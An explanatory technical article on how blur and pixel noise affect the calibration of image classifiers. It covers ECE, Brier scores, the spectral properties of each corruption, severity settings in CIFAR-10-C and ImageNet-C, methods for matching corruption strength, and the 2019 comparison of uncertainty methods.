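# How blur and pixel noise affect the calibration of image models

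## Calibration, blur and pixel noise explained

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. It also outputs its confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the chosen label. People who build systems around classifiers want to act on this number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

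Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them are right.

Many photographs are of lower quality than the ones a model was trained on. The lens may be out of focus, or a sensor in dim light may add speckle to every pixel. Researchers imitate this damage by using programs to alter clean test images without changing their correct labels. They call each kind of alteration a corruption, and blur and pixel noise are two of the most common. Both can make a classifier less accurate, but it is less clear whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and whether it does so as reliably for noise as for blur.

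### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* is correct, for every *p* from 0 to 1. No finite test set can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and to compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

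$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, $|B_m|$ is the size of that set, *n* is the number of predictions in all *M* bins, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is the average confidence in the bin. An ECE of 0 is the best possible. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

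ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident (confidence higher than accuracy) or underconfident (confidence lower than accuracy). In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) ranks overconfidence as the worse fault because it gives a false sense of security, and points out that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Bins keep these opposite errors from cancelling out. For example, suppose a model makes 50 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.5, and 35 in each group are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but confidence differs from accuracy by 0.2 in each group, so the ECE is 0.2. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy, and it can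 be much larger.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that ECE can depend on how the bins are drawn and becomes unstable on small test sets. ECE also uses only the probability of the chosen label, not how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

### Three conditions, with invented numbers

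The figures in this table are invented. A model classifies the same 100 images in three conditions, clean, blurred and with pixel noise. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it gives every image within a condition the same confidence. All the predictions for that condition then fall into one bin, and the ECE is the absolute difference between the first two columns.

| Condition (invented) | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
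|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Blurred | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Noisy | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Blur lowers accuracy by 0.22 and confidence by 0.17, so the ECE rises by only the difference, 0.05. Noise lowers accuracy by 0.47 but confidence by only 0.15, so the ECE rises by 0.32. Someone who saw only the confidence would trust this model slightly more on the noisy images than on the blurred ones, although it gets fewer than half of the noisy ones right.

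Suppose noise had instead lowered confidence to 0.48. The model would still be wrong on 55 images out of 100, too many for most purposes, but its ECE would be 0.03, the same as on clean images. A drop in accuracy does not by itself harm calibration. If a model starts out slightly overconfident, as this one and many other networks do, its overconfidence grows only when confidence falls less than accuracy. Confidence can also fall too far. At 0.30, the model would be underconfident on the noisy images by 0.15, which is also a calibration error, though a less dangerous one.

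Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, expect accuracy to drop as test images become less like the training data. Ideally, they would like the model's uncertainty to rise at the same time, so that its calibration stays about the same.

### Low calibration error without useful confidence

A model can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence scores are useless. Valdenegro-Toro gives the simplest case, a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. If the model is right on 70 of 100 images and gives each one a confidence of 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores can't be used to identify the 30 wrong answers.

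A second invented model is also right on 70 of 100 images. It gives 50 images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5 and gets 25 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because 25 of its 30 errors are in the low-confidence half.

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this second property. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The second model has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 850/2) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

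A model can also have a perfect AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it gives 0.99 confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 0.85 to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, since a threshold at 0.9 would catch every mistake, but its ECE is about 0.26. So if noise leaves a model's AUROC unchanged, its calibration still has to be measured separately. Nor does a low ECE on blurred images show that the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

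The Brier score responds to both properties at once. For one image it is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

*K* is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class *k*, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Some papers leave out the division by *K*, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The Brier score uses no bins and is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by giving the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Ovadia and colleagues stress, so uninformative answers can get a perfect ECE.

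A simplified version of the score uses only the chosen answer. It squares the difference between the model's confidence in that answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The constant model above averages 0.21, and the model with two confidence levels averages 0.17. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second scores better because its confidence gives more information about which answers are likely to be right.

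The Brier score can also change with accuracy when calibration stays the same. If every prediction has confidence *c* and accuracy is *a*, the simplified score equals *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)². Only the second term measures calibration error. In the three invented conditions, the score rises from 0.07 on clean images to 0.22 on blurred ones, almost entirely because of the first term. On noisy images it reaches 0.37, of which miscalibration contributes 0.12. Ovadia and colleagues express the full Brier score as "uncertainty" minus "resolution" plus "reliability". Uncertainty depends only on how varied the true labels are, resolution is how far the predictions usefully depart from the average, and reliability is the calibration error. A worse Brier score on corrupted images may therefore mean only that the images are harder to classify.

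### What noise and blur do to pixels

Write *x* for the clean image, as a grid of brightness values, and *y* for the corrupted one. Pixel noise is an addition:

$$y = x + n$$

With Gaussian noise, each entry of *n* is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. What happens at one pixel has no bearing on what happens next door. (Programs usually clip the result to the range a pixel can hold, which spoils the independence from *x* a little at very dark and very bright spots.)

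Blur is a weighted average, which mathematicians write as a convolution:

$$y = k * x$$

Each pixel of *y* is a weighted average of the pixels of *x* around the same place, with weights given by the kernel *k*. The weights add up to 1, so overall brightness does not change. For defocus blur, the kernel is a disc of equal weights, because an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light over a disc. A wider disc blurs more, and a larger σ makes more noise. Test sets fix the disc width and σ at a few strength settings called severities.

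The difference between blur and pixel noise is easiest to see on a uniform patch, such as a row of pixels from a plain wall, all at 0.5. Blur leaves the row unchanged, while noise with σ = 0.1 turns it into something like 0.43, 0.61, 0.52, 0.38, adding texture that the wall does not have.

A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. In a row of one-pixel stripes with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on, this changes the dark pixels to 0.6 and the bright ones to 0.4. The contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the dark and bright stripes swap places. A gradual wave of light and dark that repeats every 32 pixels keeps about 99 per cent of its contrast under the same blur.

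### Spatial frequency

Those stripes and that gentle wave differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad shading is low frequency, while fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies. Brightness can vary horizontally, vertically or at an angle, so a spatial frequency has a horizontal and a vertical part (Batterman and Woodward, 2025, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*).

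Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is. Running the transform backwards recovers every pixel exactly. The square of a wave's strength is its power, or energy, and a plot of power against frequency is the image's power spectrum.

Spectra of photographs look remarkably alike. Power falls with frequency *f* roughly as

$$P(f) = \frac{A}{f^{\alpha}}$$

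where *A* depends on the picture's contrast. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, a review of work on vision, put the typical exponent α near 2, so that a wave of twice the frequency has a quarter of the power. The exponent does vary with the pictures. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, found values slightly above 2 for five photographs of New York streets. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, got 2.45 from a set of everyday photographs and suggested that the smooth surfaces of man-made objects were the reason. The fit by Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, to small greyscale pictures comes out at about 3. All of these put most of an image's energy at low frequencies.

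In images with a spectrum of this shape, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which is called short-range pixel correlation. You can see this by zooming in on a photograph. Slow waves barely change from one pixel to the next, so an image made mostly of slow waves cannot change much either. The link between spectrum and correlation is exact, because the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the function that gives pixel correlation at each distance. Simoncelli plotted pairs of pixels 1, 4 and 16 places apart and found that their values were strongly correlated, though less so as the distance grew.

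Randono explains the idea with a bet. A stranger picks a photograph, reveals the brightness of one pixel and asks for the brightness of another. If the first is very bright, near the top of the frame and a few pixels from the second, both may well belong to the sky, so "bright" is a good guess. People are good at such guesses. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a 1987 experiment in which Kersten asked volunteers to fill in missing pixels of a picture with 16 brightness levels. Each pixel could carry up to 4 bits of information. Judging by how often the volunteers guessed right, it carried about 1.4 bits, and the rest could be predicted from the surrounding pixels.

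In Gaussian noise, no pixel's value helps predict any other's. Randono generated noise with the same average and spread of pixel values as the photographs, and it looked nothing like them. Its spectrum is flat, meaning that it has equal variance at all frequencies, and *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for such noise, white noise.

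White noise favours no frequency, so the common label "high-frequency" is accurate only by comparison with natural images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explicitly uses the term in this relative sense. In a picture 224 pixels wide, frequencies run from 1 to 112 waves across the frame. The band from 56 to 112 holds about 15 per cent of the variation in a photograph with an exponent of 2, and about 5 per cent with Dieleman's exponent. The same band holds about 75 per cent of the variation in white noise, because there are many more distinct fine waves than coarse ones and each gets an equal share.

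### Adding fine detail and taking it away

When noise is added to a photograph, the two spectra add. The photograph is much stronger than the noise at low frequencies and much weaker at high frequencies. The two are equal where $A/f^2 = \sigma^2$, at a frequency of $\sqrt{A}/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the frequency below which the photograph is stronger. Dieleman compares the noise to a rising tide that leaves less and less of the image above the waterline. This comparison holds for averages over many photographs. A single photograph has a bumpier spectrum, and the change from image to noise is gradual.

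Blurring an image by convolving it with a kernel multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by a factor that depends only on the wave's frequency. For the three-pixel average above, and waves running along the row, the factor is (1 + 2 cos 2π*f*)/3, with *f* in waves per pixel. The factor is close to 1 for low-frequency waves and −1/3 for the finest stripes, and the minus sign is why the light and dark stripes swapped places. Wider kernels start to weaken waves at lower frequencies.

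In one respect, then, noise and blur do the same thing: both make fine detail hard to recover and leave the broad layout alone. Dieleman goes as far as to call adding noise roughly equivalent, on average, to filtering out the high frequencies. A classical result that Simoncelli sets out supports this. If one knows the spectrum of the image and the strength of the noise, and models both as Gaussian, the best estimate of the clean picture multiplies each wave of the noisy one by

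$$\frac{A/f^{\alpha}}{A/f^{\alpha} + \sigma^2}$$

This is nearly 1 at low frequencies, one half at the crossing point and nearly 0 beyond it, so at best this method turns a noisy photograph into a blurred one.

A classifier receives a noisy photograph with the noise still in it. Blur removes almost all of an image's high-frequency content, while noise adds to it. Blur also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, because each becomes an average over nearly the same patch. Noise makes them less alike, because it changes each pixel independently and at random. A short calculation on two pixels can show how much less alike they become.

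Noise adds fine-scale variation to an image and blur removes it, but the literature sometimes groups the two together. Yin and colleagues describe a corruption by the spectrum of the difference between the corrupted image and the clean one. By this measure, noise and many kinds of blur are both high-frequency corruptions, because both mainly change fine detail and the spectrum looks similar in either case. Whether detail is added or removed may matter a great deal for calibration, because a network could mistake added speckle for evidence of an object, whereas missing detail leaves it with less evidence.

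## How the corrupted-image test sets are built

Many studies of blur and noise use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two public sets of corrupted images that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. CIFAR-10-C comes from the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as frog and ship. ImageNet-C comes from the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, which are much larger and have 1,000 possible labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to every image at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of each.

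Calibration depends heavily on the strength of each corruption. If a model is more overconfident on noisy images than on blurred ones, the cause may be the type of corruption, or the noise may have been set stronger than the blur.

### Fifteen corruptions in four families

The four families are noise, blur, weather and digital. The three types of noise are Gaussian noise, which imitates a sensor in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete units; and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. The four blurs are defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur (the camera moves quickly towards the object) and glass blur (the view through frosted glass). The weather family covers snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital family covers contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

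Two of the blurs do more than average each pixel with a fixed set of neighbours. Glass blur smooths the image, swaps nearby pixels at random and smooths it again. Zoom blur averages the image with a series of enlarged copies, so it damages areas near the edges of the frame more than the centre. A result averaged over all the blurs therefore combines rather different kinds of damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the 15 corruptions only for testing. They discourage training on them and ask anyone who does to say so clearly, because a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. They cite a 2016 experiment in which Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one type of blur and found that this was not enough to handle other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for choosing settings, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur,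 spatter and saturation.

This rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between noise and blur, because it allows training with other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of uniform noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise but nothing like defocus blur. Comparing a network's results on those two would be unfair if it had been trained with uniform noise. The same problem arises if a model is tuned on speckle noise but not on Gaussian blur.

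### The settings behind each severity

Each corruption has its own list of settings, and a severity is only a position in that list. The table gives the values in YAMLE, a code library that adapts the original programs. The noise level σ is on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the radius is in pixels.

| Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise σ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
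| CIFAR-10-C, defocus radius | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-C, defocus radius | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The defocus disc covers every pixel whose centre lies within its radius. On ImageNet-C, a disc of radius 6 averages 113 pixels, and one of radius 10 averages 317. On CIFAR-10-C, the radius is below 1 at severities 1 to 3, so the disc covers only the pixel itself and adds no blur. All the blur at these severities comes from a second step, a light Gaussian smoothing over a 3 by 3 block, meant to soften the disc's jagged edge. Each pixel's own value gets a weight of about 84 per cent at severity 1 and 45 per cent at severity 3, and its eight neighbours share the rest. Severity 5 is a plain average over the 3 by 3 block.

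Severity-5 noise is nearly four times as strong in ImageNet-C as in CIFAR-10-C, where its level of 0.10 falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The strongest defocus blur is about 9 per cent of the picture's width in both sets (3 pixels out of 32 in CIFAR-10-C and 21 out of 224 in ImageNet-C). Noise could therefore harm calibration more than blur on ImageNet-C but less on CIFAR-10-C simply because of the different noise levels in this table.

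### Why equal severities are not equally strong

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured what each severity does to an image. They applied the ImageNet-C programs to photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and compared each damaged copy with its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). With pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

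$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. Lower means more damage. At 20 dB the typical pixel value is off by 0.1, and every further drop of 6 dB doubles the error. Another of their measures, LPIPS, compares the responses of a trained neural network to the two images, and higher means more damage.

| Measure | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
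|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Defocus blur, PSNR (dB) | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Gaussian noise, LPIPS | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur, LPIPS | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

At severity 3, noise changes the typical pixel value by about 0.16 and defocus blur by about 0.08. By PSNR, the mildest noise is about as strong as severity-3 blur, and even the strongest blur is weaker than severity-2 noise. By LPIPS, noise is also stronger, but the gap is smaller. Severity-3 noise is stronger than severity-4 blur but weaker than severity-5 blur. So a study that compares the two at severity 3 uses noise that is stronger than the blur, and how much stronger depends on the measure.

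Even within one corruption, a higher severity number doesn't always mean more damage. Glass blur gave 20.9 dB at severity 3 and 21.3 dB at severity 4, so severity 4 did slightly less damage by this measure.

The name of a corruption doesn't determine its strength either. Becker and colleagues compared two programs called "Gaussian blur", one from ImageNet-C and one used by ARNIQA, a model for judging image quality. The ImageNet-C program is a stress test for classifiers, and the standard deviation of its blur kernel rises from 1 pixel at severity 1 to 6 pixels at severity 5. The ARNIQA program follows a scale meant to reflect how people perceive image quality. At severity 1, the ImageNet-C version gave 27.5 dB, while the ARNIQA version left the images practically unchanged. The ARNIQA version reached 27.4 dB only at severity 3, where the ImageNet-C version gave 22.9 dB. The strength of "Gaussian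 blur, severity 3" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper names the program.

### The length of a change, worked through

A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. These values can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and corrupting the image moves that point. The distance it moves is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

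For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, each squared change averages 0.01, so the expected squared length is 30.72 and the length is about

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$$

This ignores clipping, which shortens the step a little. The length hardly varies from one image to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, because the large and small values among the 3,072 independent draws even out.

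Unlike with noise, the length of the change that blur makes depends on the image. Defocus blur at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C is a 3 by 3 average. It leaves a blank wall unchanged, so the length is 0. On a smooth wave of brightness between 0.2 and 0.8 that repeats every 32 pixels, the length is about 0.15. On one-pixel stripes of 0.2 and 0.8, every value moves by 0.4 and the length is about 22. The same blur setting can therefore produce a change far shorter than the noise or four times as long.

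Blur can also change a picture only by a limited amount, because at its strongest it roughly replaces every pixel with the picture's average colour. In a picture whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, that corresponds to a PSNR of 12 dB. ImageNet-C's strongest noise changes the COCO photographs more than this, giving a PSNR of 10.6 dB, which no amount of blur could match.

### Three ways to match strength

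The simplest way to match the strength of blur and noise is to blur each image, measure its Euclidean distance from the original, and add noise of the same length to the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise's standard deviation σ is then that distance divided by √3072. Matching each image separately is better than matching only the average, which gives smooth images too much noise for their blur and detailed ones too little.

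This kind of match can show whether the form of a change matters when its size is fixed. It also works for noise confined to chosen frequencies, so it is useful for testing explanations based on spatial frequency. It cannot show that two corruptions make an image equally hard to recognise. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied Gaussian noise, motion blur and a colour change to a photograph of a rose hip, each with the same largest change to any single value. The picture still showed a rose hip, but a fourth change of the same size turned it into a picture of something else. They measured size by the largest single change rather than the length, but the objection applies to both. If noise lowers accuracy more than blur at equal length, a rise in ECE may only reflect harder images.

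In CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise and motion blur are fairly well matched in strength at severities 1 and 2. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured 28.1 dB for noise and 27.8 dB for blur at severity 1, and 24.6 dB and 24.4 dB at severity 2. In ImageNet-C the two match only at severity 2, and by severity 5 the noise is 4.6 dB stronger.

**Equal image similarity.** A second approach replaces pixel distance with a measure closer to human judgement, such as LPIPS or the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. At severity 2 on ImageNet-C, noise and motion blur have almost the same PSNR, but Zhang and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.46 for noise and 0.63 for blur, so the noisy images are more damaged by SSIM.

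Matching by similarity helps answer a practical question, which is whether a model's confidence is equally reliable on two images that look equally bad to a person. However, the similarity measures disagree with one another, and none was designed to predict a classifier's errors. LPIPS also relies on a neural network that may have the same weakness to noise as the classifier under test. Becker and colleagues present their measurements only as a description of image damage and warn against using them to measure difficulty.

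Zhang and colleagues built a suite of ten corruptions. They wrote six that imitate camera sensor faults and similar damage, including dead pixels, lost scan lines and dust, and took the other four from the Hendrycks and Dietterich files. Before running any model, they measured PSNR and SSIM on 500 images per data set. They then set the severity scales for the six new corruptions so that PSNR was near 25 dB at severity 1 and near 12 to 14 dB at severity 5, with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at severity 5. Even so, they conclude that severity levels are comparable within a corruption type, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across types.

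Their ImageNet results at severity 5 support this. Blocking out large patches changed the pixels more than Gaussian noise did, with a PSNR of 11.8 dB against 13.4 dB. Yet the three models they tested, which classify an image by first scoring it on a list of named concepts, were right on 47 to 54 per cent of the patched images and only 5 to 9 per cent of the noisy ones. SSIM would have ranked those two corruptions correctly, but it misranks Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Salt-and-pepper noise was further from the clean image by both PSNR and SSIM, but all three models did worst on Gaussian noise.

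**Equal accuracy loss.** The third method is to adjust the noise level and blur radius until the model is equally accurate on both kinds of image, then compare its confidence on them. The invented classifier from earlier had accuracy 0.70 and confidence 0.78 on blurred images, and accuracy 0.45 and confidence 0.80 on noisy ones. If weaker noise raises its accuracy to 0.70 and its confidence is then also 0.78, the large calibration error under noise came only from the strength of the noise. If its confidence is instead 0.90, noise inflates confidence in a way that blur does not.

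The most direct way to compare calibration under two corruptions is at equal accuracy, because any difference in average confidence is then a difference in overconfidence. This needs no new images, since one can plot ECE against accuracy for all five severities of each corruption and compare the two curves where their accuracy ranges overlap.

But the match holds for only one model. Another may need quite different noise to reach the same accuracy, so each model in a comparison gets its own settings. Comparing at equal accuracy also hides how much harm each corruption normally does. A user needs to know, for example, if ordinary dim-light noise ruins accuracy while ordinary lens blur barely reduces it. In real cameras, noise and blur are not matched in this way, and real lens blur does not have the shape of a uniform disc.

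Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty more loosely. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. On this scale, where AlexNet scores 100, the later and widely used ResNet-50 scores 80 for Gaussian noise and 75 for defocus blur. The division makes error rates easier to compare but doesn't change the images, so a model's confidence is still measured on corruptions of unequal difficulty.

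### Files and software

The original download is the safest source of corrupted images. The project's instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the stored files over computing corruptions on the fly, so that everyone tests on identical images. In each CIFAR-10-C file, the first 10,000 images have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5, according to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019).

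ImageNet-C is stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so its noisy images also have a little compression damage. Noise with σ = 0.18 should give a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.9 dB before clipping. Becker and colleagues measured 15.8 dB on the COCO photographs, but Zhang and colleagues measured 18.4 dB on the ImageNet-C files. On CIFAR-10-C, which stores plain pixel values, their measurements agree with the calculation to within about 0.3 dB. Compression probably explains part of the gap on ImageNet-C, because JPEG discards fine detail, which is where most of the noise is.

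Several packages can apply the corruptions to other images. The imagecorruptions package, on PyPI, extends the original functions. TensorFlow has a generator with fixed randomness, so repeated runs give the same images. However, version 3.1.0 corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing, so results from before and after that change may differ. YAMLE implements motion blur differently from the original. Becker and colleagues released imdeg, a library that applies corruptions and measures their strength. For calibration, *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made corrupted data sets and code for accuracy, the Brier score and ECE.

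### A protocol for comparing blur and noise

1. Report every corruption type and severity separately, beside the clean result. An average over all 15 types says nothing about blur and noise, and a family average mixes defocus blur with shuffled pixels. Give the program, its version, the settings and the measured strength. Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, who reuse the ImageNet-C settings to test programs that estimate motion in video, say outright that their severities do not imply equal distortion across types.

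2. Print accuracy, average confidence and the Brier score next to ECE. On clean ImageNet photographs, Lafage and colleagues found that a deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, had higher accuracy than a single network (82.2 against 80.7 per cent) and a better Brier score, but a worse ECE. Any one of these columns alone would have given a partial picture.

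3. Compare blur and noise at equal accuracy and also at equal pixel distance. If noise comes out worse both ways, a mismatch in strength is an unlikely explanation.

4. Train each model several times from different random seeds and show the spread. Lafage and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, and Zhang and colleagues used three for every result that involved a newly fitted part. A gap between blur and noise that is smaller than the spread between seeds is weak evidence.

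5. Fit everything on clean data. This includes the choice of which saved version of a network to test, and temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number to correct its confidence. Keep noise and blur out of the training images too, or at least list every distortion used there, since practice on one of them would tilt the comparison.

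## The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods on corrupted images

By 2019 researchers had several methods for improving the calibration of neural networks, but no large study had compared how well they worked on data that differed from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, ran one, using the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C for images. Many later papers copied their set-up, including plots that combined all the corruption types, which make it hard to compare blur with noise.

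### Five ways to produce a confidence

The simplest method takes the network's own output. The last layer gives each class *k* a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these is the confidence. With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 0, it is 0.94.

Temperature scaling divides every score by one number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the same three scores give a confidence of 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Practitioners choose the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of images the network did not train on.

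Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Most people turn dropout off after training, but this method leaves it on and runs the network on the same test image many times (128 in this study), each time with different units switched off. The prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities.

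A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several networks that share a design and training data but start from different random weights. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks.

Variational inference replaces single weights with probability distributions. In the version tested, each uncertain weight has its own normal distribution, and training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise

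$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

where *q* is the learned distribution over the weights *w*, *D* is the training data and *p*(*w*) is a prior, chosen beforehand. The first term is small when weights drawn from *q* fit the data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as *q* moves away from the prior. At test time one draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues gave distributions to only one layer in each block of the network, so this is a much rougher approximation than full Bayesian averaging.

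The last three methods all average over different predictions, which can lower confidence on difficult images. Suppose five networks must choose between "cat" and "dog", and each gives its own choice a probability of 0.9. If all five choose "cat", the ensemble's confidence is 0.9. If three choose "cat" and two choose "dog", it is 0.58. Temperature scaling uses only one network, so it can't lower confidence this way. But averaging helps only if the networks disagree. If a corruption pushes all five towards the same wrong answer, the ensemble still gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

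### The design

The networks were ResNets, a standard design for image classification, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. The training images were changed only by random flips and crops, so the networks were not trained on added noise or blur. All the fitting, including the choice of temperature, used clean images.

Ovadia and colleagues tested 16 corruption types at five severities, producing 80 corrupted copies of each test set. The 16 types are one more than the standard 15 and include Gaussian blur, one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions. Variational inference appears only in the CIFAR-10 results because it was difficult to get working on ImageNet.

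An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so any advantage might come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters per layer. At medium and high severity, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller ones.

### Calibration error on the 80 corrupted sets

Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe. In a blog post from January 2020, two of the paper's authors, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, described the models as becoming "confidently wrong" instead of increasingly unsure. The paper shows the results for each severity only as box plots, without printed values. The appendix tables pool the severities and give the quartiles of ECE over all the corrupted sets. An upper quartile of 0.288, for example, means that ECE was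 at least 0.288 on a quarter of those sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
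| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |

The ensemble's advantage is in the cases where calibration is worst. At the lower quartile for CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and dropout both have a smaller ECE than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE is 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for plain softmax. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper-quartile ECE is about a third of the plain network's. In the box plots, the methods have similar ECEs under mild corruption, and the ensemble has the lowest under strong corruption.

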